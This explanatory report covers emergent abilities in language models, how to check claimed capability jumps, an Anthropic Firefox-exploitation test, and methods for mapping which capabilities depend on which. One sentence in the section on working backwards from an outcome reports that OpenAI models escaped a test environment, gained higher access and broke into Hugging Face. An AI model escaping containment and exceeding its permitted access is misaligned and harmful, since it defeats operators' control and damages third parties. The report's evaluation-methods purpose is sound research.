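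In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) compared models by training loss instead of size. Loss reflects how much a model has learned, and a small model trained on a lot of text can learn as much as a larger one trained on less. They trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, and tested them on 12 sets of questions. Models with the same loss scored about the same, whatever their size.

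On eight of the test sets, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, which contained exam questions and mathematical word problems in both languages, every model stayed at chance until its loss fell to about 2.2. Improvement began suddenly at that point, but scores then climbed gradually.

Du and colleagues checked whether harsh scoring had produced the bend in the results for the two sets of exam questions. The bend remained when they plotted the probability that a model gave to the right option. The Brier score was harder to interpret because it improved even before the threshold. They pointed out that a model can improve its Brier score without learning anything about the questions. On four-option questions, a model that always gives option A a probability of 100 per cent scores 1.5 (lower is better). A model that gives each option 25 per cent scores 0.75, though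 it is no better at identifying the right answer. Only a score below 0.75 is evidence that a model can distinguish right answers from wrong ones, and the models reached that level only after the loss had passed the threshold.

Du and colleagues suspected that the same problem affected Schaeffer's LaMDA result. From the published numbers, they thought only the largest LaMDA model had beaten the score for equal guesses. If so, the smaller models' smooth improvement was not improvement at the task. This reading depends on a guess about how Schaeffer and his co-authors scaled their scores.

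Du's results therefore show that continuous metrics don't always remove a threshold. They don't overturn Schaeffer's arithmetic results or his warning about small samples. The figure of 2.2 applies only to models trained on that text, since a different mixture of documents or a different way of dividing words into tokens would change the loss. It also doesn't show what the models had learned at that point. Du and colleagues thought the late improvement was more likely due to the difficulty of the questions than to models having to learn the multiple-choice format first, because scores on a reading test with a similar format improved from the beginning.

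Most of this evidence comes from one training run at each model size. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) examines repeated runs. A number called the seed determines a model's random initial weights and the random order of its training data. The researchers trained small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40 digits, using 200 seeds for each model size and keeping everything else the same.

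At many sizes, the runs split into models that had learned a method that worked on longer numbers and models that had not, with few in between. Following one seed from size to size could show a steady line or a sudden jump, depending on the seed. The most common result jumped at a certain size, but the share of successful runs and the accuracy of those runs mostly rose gradually.

The split also appeared in a language model. The researchers reset the last layer of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, to random values and continued training it on a mixture of news and MMLU questions. They did this 80 times for each mixture. With 5 per cent MMLU questions, most models scored near zero because they did not answer in the required format. With 10 per cent, one group still scored near zero while another scored at chance or better. Above 20 per cent, all 80 were in the better group.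 The two groups remained when the researchers measured the probability of the right answer instead of accuracy, so accuracy scoring had not created them.

An average can hide a split between runs that succeed and runs that fail. In another experiment, models learned to turn English statements into questions from examples that fitted two rules, one correct and one too simple. The smallest models scored around 70 per cent, while most of the largest scored 100 per cent and some scored zero. Seven models scoring 100 per cent and three scoring zero would also average 70 per cent. In a counting task, average accuracy fell over some range of model sizes because fewer runs succeeded, even though the successful runs kept improving.

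Zhao and colleagues show that individual models can differ sharply even under a continuous metric, so not every jump is an artefact of scoring. But an ability can become possible at a smaller size than the one at which a given run jumps. In the addition task, the first successes came at three layers or a width of two units, well below the sizes at which most runs succeeded. There may still be a minimum size below which no run succeeds, and the results do not affect the cases that Schaeffer explained by scoring alone. It is unknown whether runs of frontier models also split into successes and failures, because repeating their training 80 times would cost too much.

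### A procedure for any reported jump

An evaluator can begin by rescoring the saved answers with partial credit. This takes little work and changes only the scoring, not the model's behaviour. The new score needs a sensible zero point, which on a multiple-choice test is the score for giving every option the same probability. If the partial-credit score rises steadily across models while the strict score jumps, the underlying skill probably grew gradually. If both scores stay flat and then rise together, strict scoring alone does not explain the jump.

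Next, the evaluator should find out how many attempts the low scores are based on. A model with a 1 per cent success rate has a 37 per cent chance of failing all of 100 independent attempts. As a rule of thumb, if a model fails all n attempts, its true success rate could be as high as about 3/n. A score of zero out of 50 is therefore compatible with a rate of 6 per cent, and zero out of 300 with a rate of 1 per cent. Repeated attempts at the same question provide less evidence than the same number of attempts at different questions, because a model that fails a question once is likely to fail it again.

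Repeating the training shows how much luck was involved. Suppose 30 per cent of training runs succeed at one model size and 60 per cent at the next. A developer who trains one model of each size has a 42 per cent chance of seeing a failure followed by a success, which looks like a jump even though the success rate only doubled. Running a finished model many times measures only that model's consistency, not how much results vary between training runs. Where full repetition is too expensive, an evaluator can retrain part of a model, as Zhao did with Qwen, or look for the same jump in models from other developers. Plotting every run also helps, because an average can hide a split between runs that succeed and runs that fail.

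The evaluator should next check for contamination, the leaking of test questions or answers into the training data. A good way to do this is to use new questions of the same kind, written after the training data ends. The evaluator should also check that the old and new models had the same tools, instructions, time and number of attempts, and that the same grader marked both models' answers.

Cybench, a public set of security challenges, provides a small example. In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026), which describes the model's pre-release tests, Anthropic warned that its Cybench results might not match earlier ones because it had found correct answers marked as failures. Comparing the new model's corrected score with an older model's uncorrected score would have exaggerated the gain. The new model also had 10 attempts at each challenge, while the others had 30.

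The more tests someone searches, the more likely they are to find a jump by chance. If one test out of 200 shows a jump, the jump should appear again on a fresh set of similar tasks before anyone treats it as real.

The evaluator also needs to decide whether the strict score reflects what users need. Partial credit suits a translation, which is still useful with one clumsy sentence, but not a password, which fails if one character is wrong. If a jump disappears under partial credit and users would value partial success, the claim of a sudden jump is weak. If it disappears but users need the whole result, the gain in usefulness is real and may be sudden, even though skill improved gradually. The evaluator can then check whether weak parts or long chains of steps explain it. A jump that remains under partial credit, with a large sample and several runs, is more likely to reflect a sudden change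 in the model itself.

### A browser-security test in 2026

The same April system card includes a jump large enough to try the procedure on. An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had helped find security flaws in version 147 of the Firefox browser, which Mozilla then fixed. Anthropic turned these flaws into a test of whether a model, working in a closed environment, could use one to take control of a copy of the browser component that runs programs. The test had five trials from each of 50 starting points, 250 in all. Each trial scored 0 for no progress, 0.5 for partial control and 1 for full control.

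The percentages for the first three models below come from *Firefox 147*, an unofficial summary that gives the values in the card's chart. The others come from Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026).

| Model | Full success | At least partial success |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | About 0% | 4.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.8% | 15.2% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 72.4% | 84.0% |
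| Claude Mythos 5 | 88.4% | 90.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 52.4% | 87.2% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 98.0% | At least 98.0% |

Counting only full successes, Mythos Preview scored 90 times as high as Opus 4.6. If partial control earns half marks, Opus 4.6 averages 8 per cent and Mythos Preview 78 per cent. The ratio falls to about ten, which is still a very large gain. But this scoring has only three grades, so a model could improve a good deal without reaching the next one.

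With 250 trials, the difference between 2 successes (0.8 per cent) and 181 (72.4 per cent) is too large to be luck in the individual trials. But Anthropic found that almost every successful run relied on the same two flaws, even when the model had started from a different one, so the trials were far from 250 separate problems. The high score therefore shows that Mythos Preview could reliably use those two flaws, but it is much weaker evidence of how the model would do on others.

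Anthropic also ran a variant without the two flaws, and Mythos Preview still did better than the older models. Overall, it could use four different flaws to gain full control, whereas Opus 4.6 could use one, and not reliably. The rise from one flaw to four describes how far the skill had broadened better than the rise from 0.8 to 72.4 per cent does.

Surprisingly, Sonnet 4.6, the weakest of the three models, did better in the variant, where the two easiest flaws were missing. After reading a few of its runs, Anthropic suggested that on the main test the model had identified those flaws as promising, spent its effort on them and failed to finish, while in the variant it explored other flaws and had more success. If so, its low score on the main test partly reflected a poor choice of target, and part of an apparent jump between models may be a change in how well they choose targets.

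Nobody outside Anthropic can repeat the training of these models. Later models are a partial substitute. Three more of them scored above 50 per cent, so the result was not an accident of one training run, but they all come from one developer and probably share data and methods. Opus 5 scored 52.4 per cent, an intermediate result that counts against the idea that a model either has this ability completely or lacks it.

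Contamination is a greater concern for the newer scores. Mythos 5.1's training data runs to June 2026, after the makers of Firefox had fixed the flaws, so the model may have learned from published accounts of them, and its 98 per cent may reflect both skill and memory. The April and September descriptions of the test are almost the same, but the wording for the middle grade differs, so comparisons of partial success assume that the marking stayed the same.

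Full control matters most for judging the danger, and partial success alone would have hidden an important difference. Opus 5 and Mythos 5 scored 87.2 and 90.0 per cent on partial success but were 36 points apart on full control. Anthropic likewise reported in its July card that Opus 5 had become better at finding flaws but remained well behind Mythos 5 at using them. Even full control in the test falls short of a successful attack on a real user, because the test environment left out several of the browser's protections.

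The gain between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview holds up as a real improvement in a narrow skill, though the headline percentages make it look broader than it was. The gain does not show a cascade. Anthropic did not train Opus 5 specifically for security work and attributes its security skill to general improvement. If that is right, the browser scores rose along with many other abilities, and we cannot tell from this test which of those abilities the skill depended on.

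## Mapping which capabilities depend on which

An investigator who has confirmed that a gain is real still has to find out which other capabilities depend on it. A dependency map shows this with an arrow from each prerequisite to each capability that needs it. To draw one, people ask experts or a language model, work backwards from an outcome, compare the test results of many models, or study records of what agents have done. All these methods produce candidate arrows, which only an experiment can confirm.

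Evaluators must also decide what goes on the map. If an entry is as broad as "reasoning", almost everything will depend on it and the arrows will carry little information. *From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities* (Fang, Wo and colleagues, 2026) lists 14 domains divided into 91 narrower skills. These divisions are based on human cognitive science, not on how language models work, so they may not be the ones that matter for AI. In the paper's classification of research papers by domain, six domains each appeared in fewer than 2 per cent of papers. An evaluator who relies on published tests will have little to put on the map in those areas and could miss a cascade that passes through them.

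### Asking experts or a language model

The simplest method starts with a list of capabilities and a short description of each. Experts then say which of the others each capability requires. A list of 100 capabilities has 9,900 possible dependencies, so researchers often give the job to a language model.

In *CurLL*, Kalyan, Lokam and colleagues (2025) mapped more than 1,300 skills this way. They took the skills from curricula for young children and arranged them in five stages. The first stage covers children up to the age of five, and each later stage covers one further year. A language model predicted which skills were prerequisites for which, and rated the strength of each dependency from 1 to 5.

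To check the map, Kalyan and colleagues counted the arrows between stages. Far more ran from earlier stages to later ones than the reverse, as expected if young children learn the foundations first. The researchers attributed the small fraction that ran backwards, including one from a stage 2 English skill to a stage 1 science skill, to the limits of their method. But this check can only reveal errors that run backwards. If the model had wrongly made a stage 1 counting skill a prerequisite for reading poetry in stage 3, that arrow would have counted in the map's favor.

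Le and Abel (2025), in *How Well Do LLMs Predict Prerequisite Skills?*, tested 13 language models on 3,196 skills from ESCO, a European classification of skills and occupations in which experts have recorded what each skill requires. Each model received the name and description of a skill and listed its prerequisites. Le and Abel compared these lists with the experts' lists using BERTScore, which measures how similar two texts are in wording and meaning and gives a perfect match a score of 1. The best model, Llama 4 Maverick, scored 0.835 and the worst, Claude 3.5 Haiku, scored 0.811. A second measure, which compared each list as a whole with the experts' list, gave scores from 0.60 to 0.71.

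Le and Abel concluded that the best models agree closely with the experts. But BERTScore pairs each prerequisite on the model's list with the most similar one on the experts' list, so even a wrong answer earns some credit, and their figures do not mean that 83 per cent of the arrows were right. In Le and Abel's own illustration, experts might list linear algebra, probability theory, calculus and basic programming as prerequisites for machine learning, while a model might list linear algebra, probability and statistics, coding fundamentals and data structures. The lists look alike, but on a dependency map the model's version would be missing the arrow from calculus and would have a doubtful one from data structures. The models also ranked differently on the two measures, with Gemini 2.0 Flash fourth on BERTScore and last on the other.

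Asking whether one capability needs another gives a more useful map than asking whether it helps. *Advancing Clinical Genomic Analysis with a Skill-Centred Agent* (2026) describes an agent with 105 skills, each a package that the agent loads for one kind of job. A language model examined all 5,460 pairs. It scored how closely the two skills were related, and separately drew a prerequisite arrow if one skill needed the other to obtain or interpret its output. Only 28 pairs, about one in 195, received an arrow. Asking whether one skill helps with another would probably have produced far more arrows and revealed less about what the agent cannot do without.

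Experts mostly know the order in which people learn, but AI systems may gain the same abilities in a different order, as their trouble with counting objects suggests. A language model trained on human textbooks will probably repeat the human order.

### Working backwards from an outcome

An evaluator can also start with a task a person might accomplish using AI, list the steps it requires, and ask which step still blocks it. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a policy research institute in Washington, applies this approach to dangerous outcomes. It compares reaching such an outcome to climbing a ladder to a gate. The gate is the point at which a particular harm, such as the release of a lethal pathogen, becomes feasible for a particular actor. The rungs are everything the actor can use to get there,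 including money, materials, staff and expertise. AI can add missing rungs, but actors start with different ones, so the same model may bring a well-equipped laboratory to the gate and leave a novice far below it.

For each case, CSIS recommends that evaluators name the outcome, the actor and the bottleneck that the model removes or weakens. They should then record how much faster, cheaper to scale or easier to conceal the activity has become, and which physical obstacles remain.

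Two biology experiments that CSIS cites show why the remaining obstacles matter. In one, non-experts using a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible plan for recovering a virus, compared with people with only the internet. In the other, 153 people carried out laboratory work, and access to mid-2025 models made no significant difference to whether they completed its stages. A trial of that size could miss a modest effect, but the results suggest that these novices needed more than a written plan.

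Experts start with more of the necessary skills and resources than novices do. In research published in August 2026, scientists used AI models to write complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, then synthesised and tested nearly 300 of them, of which sixteen worked. The team needed specially trained models, DNA synthesis and extensive laboratory screening, all of which a novice would also have to obtain. An ordinary person trying to build a nuclear weapon would still lack fissile material, however good the model's advice was. Computer attacks have fewer physical obstacles. In an incident that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026, its models escaped from a test environment, gained higher access rights, moved from one system to another and broke into the company Hugging Face, completing most of the steps themselves.

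This method identifies prerequisites that are not AI capabilities, which a map of test scores would leave out. Its main weakness is that the evaluator has to think of every route. A laboratory that cannot make a component may be able to buy it, and an AI system may find a way that no person has tried. If P₁(v), P₂(v) and so on are the sets of prerequisites for each route to an outcome v, then v becomes reachable when the system and its user together have every item in at least one set. An evaluator who has listed only P₁(v) will mistake a missing item in it for a barrier, even when the system and its user have everything in P₂(v). Watching where real attempts fail helps to correct the list, but as CSIS points out, safe tests cannot fully reproduce an advanced laboratory or a military network.

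### Inferring prerequisites from test results

In 1985 Jean-Paul Doignon and Jean-Claude Falmagne, researchers in mathematical psychology, introduced knowledge space theory, which treats prerequisites as limits on what a learner can know at one time. A knowledge state is the set of items a learner has mastered. If A is a prerequisite of B, no state contains B without A. Suppose a test covers A, B and an unrelated item, C. Without prerequisites, there would be eight possible states. Making A a prerequisite of B rules out two of them, B alone and B with C, and the remaining six make up the knowledge space.

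If almost no model passes a test of capability B without also passing a test of capability A, then A may be a prerequisite of B. A few exceptions don't rule this out, since a model can pass the test of B by guessing or fail the test of A by making a mistake on something it can usually do.

Suppose 40 models take both tests, with these results.

| | Passed A | Failed A |
|---|---|---|
| Passed B | 19 | 1 |
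| Failed B | 10 | 10 |

Of the 20 models that passed B, only one failed A. Since 11 of the 40 models failed A, we would expect five or six if the results were unrelated. If the 40 models are independent, chance would produce a result this extreme about once in 600 times. Ten models passed A without B but only one passed B without A, so B may depend on A rather than the reverse.

The same table could arise without any dependency if larger models pass both tests. Suppose 18 of the models are large and pass both. Of the 22 small models, 11 pass A and 11 fail it, and one model in each group passes B. Passing A then makes no difference to a small model's chance of passing B, yet the totals match the table above. They would also match if B did depend on A, as in the second case below.

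| Group | Passed B, among those that passed A | Passed B, among those that failed A |
|---|---|---|
| All 40 models | 19 of 29 | 1 of 11 |
| Size explains the pattern: 18 large models | 18 of 18 | No model failed A |
| Size explains the pattern: 22 small models | 1 of 11 | 1 of 11 |
| B depends on A: 18 large models | 12 of 15 | 1 of 3 |
| B depends on A: 22 small models | 7 of 14 | 0 of 8 |

To tell these cases apart, the evaluator has to compare models of about equal overall ability. If the link between A and B disappears, overall ability probably explains it, but if the link remains, a dependency is more plausible. The most informative models are those that fail some of the tests, because models that pass everything add nothing to this comparison.

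A comparison of models with equal overall ability should measure that ability with tests other than A and B. If the measure includes them, a model that passes A must do worse on another test to have the same total as a model that fails A. That other test may be B, which can hide a real dependency. Matching models on ability can also remove most of A's effect if A is a skill like careful reading, which raises scores on nearly every test. A link that remains after matching may still have another cause. A and B might both require a third capability, or a developer might have added training data that covers both.

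In *Do LLMs Exhibit Coherent Knowledge Structures in Mathematical Reasoning?*, Cui, Do and Sachan (2026) checked whether language models fit a map that experts had already drawn. They linked 4,118 mathematics questions to the concepts in New York State's school standards, which gave each question an average of 16.4 prerequisite questions. They then compared eight models with 18,066 students. When students got a question right, they had also got all its prerequisites right 72.7 per cent of the time. For the best model, Qwen3-80B, the figure was 48.2 per cent.

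That measure is strict, since one slip among 16 prerequisites counts as a failure. It is more revealing to compare a learner's accuracy on all questions with its accuracy on the prerequisites of those it got right. Students answered 79.6 per cent of all questions correctly, but 93.6 per cent of those prerequisites. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the figures were 84.0 and 84.9 per cent. So getting a hard question right strongly suggested that a student knew the foundations, but for Claude it suggested almost nothing beyond its general accuracy.

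Cui and colleagues read this as evidence that models do not follow the human structure of knowledge. Strong models may instead have mastered most of the material and lose marks through careless slips, which could fall on easy and hard questions alike. One attempt at a question is a weak test of a capability. The concept labels were also imperfect: a language model assigned them, and it got 79.3 per cent of a checked sample right. But the gap between students and models was about the same when the researchers used only the correctly labelled questions.

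The study also casts doubt on whether one dependency map applies to different models. Cui and colleagues measured how far a weaker model's correct answers were contained in a stronger model's, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is complete containment. GPT-4.1 mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.38, while groups of weaker and stronger students overlapped almost completely. If models from different developers gain abilities in different orders, pooling them as in the 40-model example can produce an order that none of them followed.

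### A causal ordering from leaderboard data

In *Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning*, Jin, Syrgkanis and colleagues (2025) tried to address these problems by comparing models that share an origin. Developers often fine-tune an existing base model, meaning they train it further for some purpose, and many of the resulting models appear on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public table of results on six benchmarks. A single pattern of variation accounted for 76 per cent of the differences in scores across 4,576 models, as one would expect if models differ mainly in overall strength. Models fine-tuned from the same base have the same size and initial training, so comparing them removes much of the difference in overall strength.

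Jin and colleagues assumed that three hidden capabilities, z₁, z₂ and z₃, lie behind the six scores. They also assumed that capabilities turn into scores by the same linear formula whatever the base model. Within each base model, the capabilities influence one another in one direction:

z₂ = a·z₁ + e₂

z₃ = b·z₁ + c·z₂ + e₃

The terms e₂ and e₃ each stand for whatever directly affects one capability, such as a particular kind of fine-tuning, and should be independent of each other. The strengths a, b and c may differ between base models, but the order must be the same for all of them. The method searches for independent sources of variation among the descendants of each base model, then for the order and scoring formula that best fit all the base models together.

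For descendants of four base models, two from the Llama family and two from Qwen, the best-fitting order was general problem-solving, then instruction following, then advanced mathematics. These names are Jin and colleagues' interpretation, based on the benchmarks that each hidden capability matched most closely. The order does not hold for every model. Five base models had similar patterns of scores, but the researchers left out Qwen2-7B because the other four fitted better without it. When they added two smaller base models in a later check, only the link from instruction following to mathematics held up.

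Jin and colleagues also trained four models on the instructions from IFEval, the benchmark for instruction following, to see whether mathematics would improve too.

| Base model | Instruction following, before and after | Advanced mathematics, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 33% → 50% | 23% → 28% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 36% → 55% | 29% → 32% |
| Llama-3-8B | 12% → 50% | 5% → 5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 16% → 63% | 13% → 12% |

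Mathematics improved only in the two Qwen models. This fits the weaker link that Jin and colleagues had estimated for Llama, and Gemma was not among the four base models in the fitted ordering. But Llama's instruction-following score rose by 38 points with no gain in mathematics, which is hard to reconcile with a general dependency. Training on a benchmark's own instructions may also have raised the benchmark score more than the underlying capability.

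Even where the link holds, it may not be the kind that belongs on a dependency map. Jin and colleagues suggest that better instruction following raises mathematics scores partly because the model formats its answers correctly. If so, the score depends on instruction following, but mathematical ability may not. Also, in a linear model, raising z₂ a little raises z₃ a little, whereas a missing prerequisite puts the later capability out of reach.

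### Using agents' work records

An agent leaves a record of which tools and skills it used, in what order, and whether the task succeeded. Even a large number of these records may not directly show which capabilities depend on which.

Some agents have libraries of thousands of skills but can load only a few at a time. If an agent loads a skill for solving an engineering problem but not the one that reads the input file, it will fail. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Graph-of-Skills*, therefore used the skills' documentation to build a dependency map, with an arrow from one skill to another wherever the first skill's output closely matched the second's input. When the search for useful skills followed the arrows forwards, instead of mainly back towards prerequisites, the agents' average score fell by 9.1 points, a bigger drop than when they used no map.

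In *SE-GoS*, Fu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tried to learn such a map from an agent's experience. They ran the agent on 87 technical tasks with a library of 1,000 skills. They drew a dependency arrow between two skills only if the agent scored at least 90 per cent on the task and used one skill before the other, and the first skill's documented outputs overlapped with the second's inputs by at least 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1.

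No pair of skills qualified. Successful runs supplied 68 pairs in the right order, but only 26 had documented inputs and outputs on both sides, and the largest overlap was 0.5. The main obstacle was poor documentation, since about two-thirds of the skills in the library had no listed inputs and about as many had no listed outputs. Eight pairs would have passed with a threshold of 0.5, but Fu and colleagues did not lower it just to obtain some arrows. They also looked for cases in which one skill wrote a file that another then read, and found 12 candidates. The documentation supported none of them, and the pairs that recurred turned out to be parallel steps within a single task.

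Their explanation, that "order by itself does not separate a prerequisite from a convention", applies to any attempt to find prerequisites in work records. An agent that always checks its spelling before running a program leaves the same kind of fixed sequence in the record as one that must install the program first.

The revised map had no dependency arrows, yet it raised the average score to 59.4 per cent, from 52.4 per cent with the original Graph-of-Skills. It linked skills that had similar descriptions or appeared together in successful work, and those links were enough to help the agent choose. A map can therefore be useful for predicting which skills an agent will use without identifying any that the agent needs.

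Records are more useful for removing arrows. If an agent repeatedly completes B without doing A, then B does not require A, even if the two often occur together. The evaluator must be sure that the agent didn't do A in some other way, for instance by reading a file itself instead of loading the skill for reading files.

### Reading a finished map for cascade risk

In the terms of *Benchmarking LLM Next-Step Recommendations with Knowledge Space Theory* (2026), a system's outer fringe is the set of capabilities that it has not yet gained but that are within its reach. A tutor would choose the next lesson from the fringe, but someone looking for a possible cascade also has to check which further capabilities each gain would make reachable. In the earlier example, gaining C made four others reachable.

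An imaginary agent can write code and search the web, but it has no long-term memory and cannot read charts or reliably check its own work. The evaluator's map shows six more capabilities that the agent does not yet have.

| Capability | Prerequisites still missing |
|---|---|
| Managing a software project for a month | Memory, self-checking |
| Keeping a company's accounts | Memory, self-checking |
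| Teaching a student a whole course | Memory, self-checking |
| Running a series of experiments | Memory, self-checking, chart reading |
| Summarising research papers | Chart reading |
| Checking a financial report | Chart reading |

Four of the capabilities the agent lacks need both memory and self-checking, so gaining memory alone would not make any of them reachable. Only three need chart reading, but gaining it would make two of them reachable immediately.

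Now suppose the agent gains both memory and chart reading. It can summarise papers and check financial reports, but its scores on the first four tasks may not have changed. All four now lack only self-checking, so gaining it would put them all within reach at once. An evaluator who tracks only those four scores would see no sign of this.

For each missing capability, the evaluator should count how many others depend on it, directly or indirectly, and how many of those lack nothing else. The first count shows how far a cascade could eventually spread, and the second shows how many capabilities could become reachable immediately. Both counts change whenever the system gains a capability. The evaluator should also check whether the missing capability is in the outer fringe, since a bottleneck the system cannot yet reach is less urgent. For a harmful outcome, the evaluator should mark prerequisites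 such as laboratory equipment separately, because improving the model's skills will not supply them.

If the evaluator leaves a real prerequisite off the map, a capability will look closer than it is, which may cause a false alarm. If the evaluator draws an arrow that doesn't exist, or overlooks another route, the capability will look further away than it is, and there may be no warning. Suppose a model appears to lack two prerequisites for a capability, and each of the two arrows has an 80 per cent chance of being real. If the chances are independent, there is a 36 per cent chance that at least one arrow is wrong and the capability is closer than it looks on the map. An evaluator who can run only a few experiments should therefore start by testing the doubtful arrows that seem to be holding back the most capabilities.

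## Testing by experiment whether one capability makes another reachable

If capability A is a prerequisite of capability B, changing A should affect B. An investigator can test this by giving A to a model that lacks it, removing A from a model that has it, or delaying when a model acquires A, and then measuring B.

| Experiment | If B changes | If B does not change | Useful comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
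| Supply A, then train for B as before | A was a missing piece for this model, though something else might have worked as well | A was not enough, or the model did not need it | Give another model equal training that does not teach A |
| Remove A from a finished model | The model uses A when it does B | The model can do B without A | Remove a part of similar size at random |
| Prevent A throughout training | This kind of training does not produce B without A, unless the change damaged the model generally | A is not a prerequisite of B | Suppress something unrelated to A |
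| Delay A | If B arrives late by a similar amount, B probably depends on A | B probably does not depend on A | Try several lengths of delay |

Removing A from a finished model can give a different result from preventing the model from learning A during training. The finished model may fail at B without A even though it could have learned B in another way. Similarly, a driver who has always used satellite navigation may get lost when it fails, even though they could have learned the roads without it.

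### Copying a pattern

In-context learning is a language model's ability to use earlier text in its input to predict what comes next, without further training. Some of this ability comes from attention heads, the parts of a transformer that bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. A transformer has several layers of these heads, and each layer works on the output of the one before.

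*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) explains how two attention heads in different layers can copy a pattern. If a story contains the name "Dursley", which the model reads as the tokens "Durs" and "ley", the heads can help the model predict "ley" when "Durs" appears again.

1. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head adds to each token a record of the token before it. The position of "ley" now carries the information that it followed "Durs".
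2. At the second "Durs", an induction head in a later layer compares the current token with these records and finds the position of "ley".
3. The induction head copies from that position, which raises the probability that "ley" comes next.

This works for any two tokens, even if they never appeared together in training. A one-layer model can't do it because the induction head needs an earlier layer to record the preceding token, and all the heads in a single layer work at the same time on the same input.

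Olsson and colleagues studied 34 transformers during training. In models with more than one layer, induction heads formed abruptly between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, and in-context learning improved sharply in the same period. The researchers acknowledged that the two changes could have a common cause. The models might have learned to combine layers at that point, which would have made induction heads and other mechanisms possible.

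To test the connection between induction heads and in-context learning, the researchers changed the model design so that an attention head could match the current token against a mixture of each earlier token and the one before it, which gave one-layer models information they normally lack. One-layer models then developed in-context learning, and deeper models developed it earlier than usual. The researchers also switched off induction heads in small finished models. In models built only from attention layers, almost all in-context learning depended on those heads. They did not run this test on their largest models.

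Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicted the 500th token of a text than the 50th. Much of that improvement can come from copying repeated phrases. But a model can also continue "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:" with "Cairo", which it can't copy from the text.

Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, tested whether this other kind of in-context learning needs induction heads. They trained a one-billion-parameter model but ignored its errors on tokens that copying could predict, which made up nearly a third of the training text. A quarter of the way through training, the model correctly continued a repeated random sequence 13 per cent of the time, compared with 94 per cent for an ordinary model. A third model, trained with errors ignored on the same number of randomly chosen tokens, also scored about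 94 per cent.

By the end of training, the model with weakened copying averaged 19.5 per cent on 34 tasks that called for new answers, and the ordinary model averaged 20.6 per cent. When the researchers removed examples that happened to contain the right answer, the model with weakened copying scored 22.1 per cent and the ordinary model 15.1 per cent. Strong copying was therefore not a prerequisite for these tasks. It is less clear whether weak copying was, because some of it remained and the main comparison used only one training run of each kind.

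Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, added short sequences of random tokens, each followed by an exact copy, to the early training of models with 0.13 to 1 billion parameters, without changing total compute. The models' induction heads became more active, but their performance on tasks with a few worked examples did not consistently improve. Models trained without these sequences also developed induction heads, so the experiment shows only that extra practice at copying brought little benefit. Supplying a capability can reveal a missing prerequisite only if the model lacks that capability to begin with.

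### Grammar

Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, studied BERT, a language model that learns by filling in missing words. Early in training, some of its attention heads suddenly begin to link grammatically related words, such as a verb and its object. Soon afterwards, the model's score on a grammar test starts to rise quickly. The test presents pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, and counts how often the model gives the grammatical one a higher probability, so guessing would score 0.50.

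The researchers added a term to the training loss that penalized or rewarded attention between grammatically related words. They trained each version three times and compared the averages after 100,000 steps.

| Training | Grammar score | Loss on missing words (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.74 | 1.77 |
| Grammatical attention suppressed throughout | 0.67 | 2.02 |
| Grammatical attention encouraged throughout | 0.74 | 2.39 |
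| Grammatical attention suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 0.75 | 1.75 |

Suppressing the attention structure throughout training lowered the grammar score and prevented its sudden rise. Chen and colleagues concluded that the structure is necessary for handling complex grammar. The results support a weaker claim, because the model still scored 0.67, well above guessing, so it had learned a good deal of grammar in some other way. Suppression also made the model worse at filling in missing words, and this general damage may explain part of the drop in the grammar score.

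In the delay experiment, suppressing the structure for 3,000 steps unexpectedly helped slightly, though the advantage faded with longer training. When suppression lasted much longer, the structure never appeared suddenly as it usually does, even after the researchers lifted the penalty. At around 6,000 steps, the suppressed models had begun to develop a different strategy, and models performed worst if the penalty ended during that change. A long delay can therefore alter what a model learns in the meantime, so an investigator should try several lengths.

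### Reasoning habits

Induction heads and grammatical attention are internal mechanisms, but a prerequisite can also be a behavior visible in a model's answers. *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues, 2025) reports such a case in reinforcement learning, where a model attempts many problems, a program scores the attempts, and the model becomes more likely to produce attempts like those that scored well.

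The researchers used the same reinforcement learning to train two models with three billion parameters each, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, on the puzzle Countdown. The goal is to reach a target number by combining given numbers with arithmetic. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models started with similarly low scores. After 250 training steps, Qwen solved about 60 per cent of the puzzles and Llama about 30 per cent.

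Gandhi and colleagues looked for four habits in the models' written reasoning: checking results, backtracking from a failed approach, setting intermediate goals, and working backwards from the target. Before reinforcement learning, Qwen showed all four much more often than Llama did, and more often than even Llama-3.1-70B, a model more than 20 times Qwen's size. As Qwen improved, it checked and backtracked more, while Llama barely started doing either.

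This was only a correlation between two models that differed in many other ways. To test whether the habits were the cause, the researchers trained Llama on 1,000 solutions to Countdown puzzles, which Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written to display chosen habits. Llama then went through the same reinforcement learning as before, and this time it did as well as Qwen or better.

The examples might instead have helped because they encouraged Llama to write longer answers, which give a model more computation before it gives its final answer. To test this, the researchers trained other copies of Llama on examples with either no reasoning or meaningless filler of the same length. These copies reached only 30 to 35 per cent after reinforcement learning, about the same as the original Llama.

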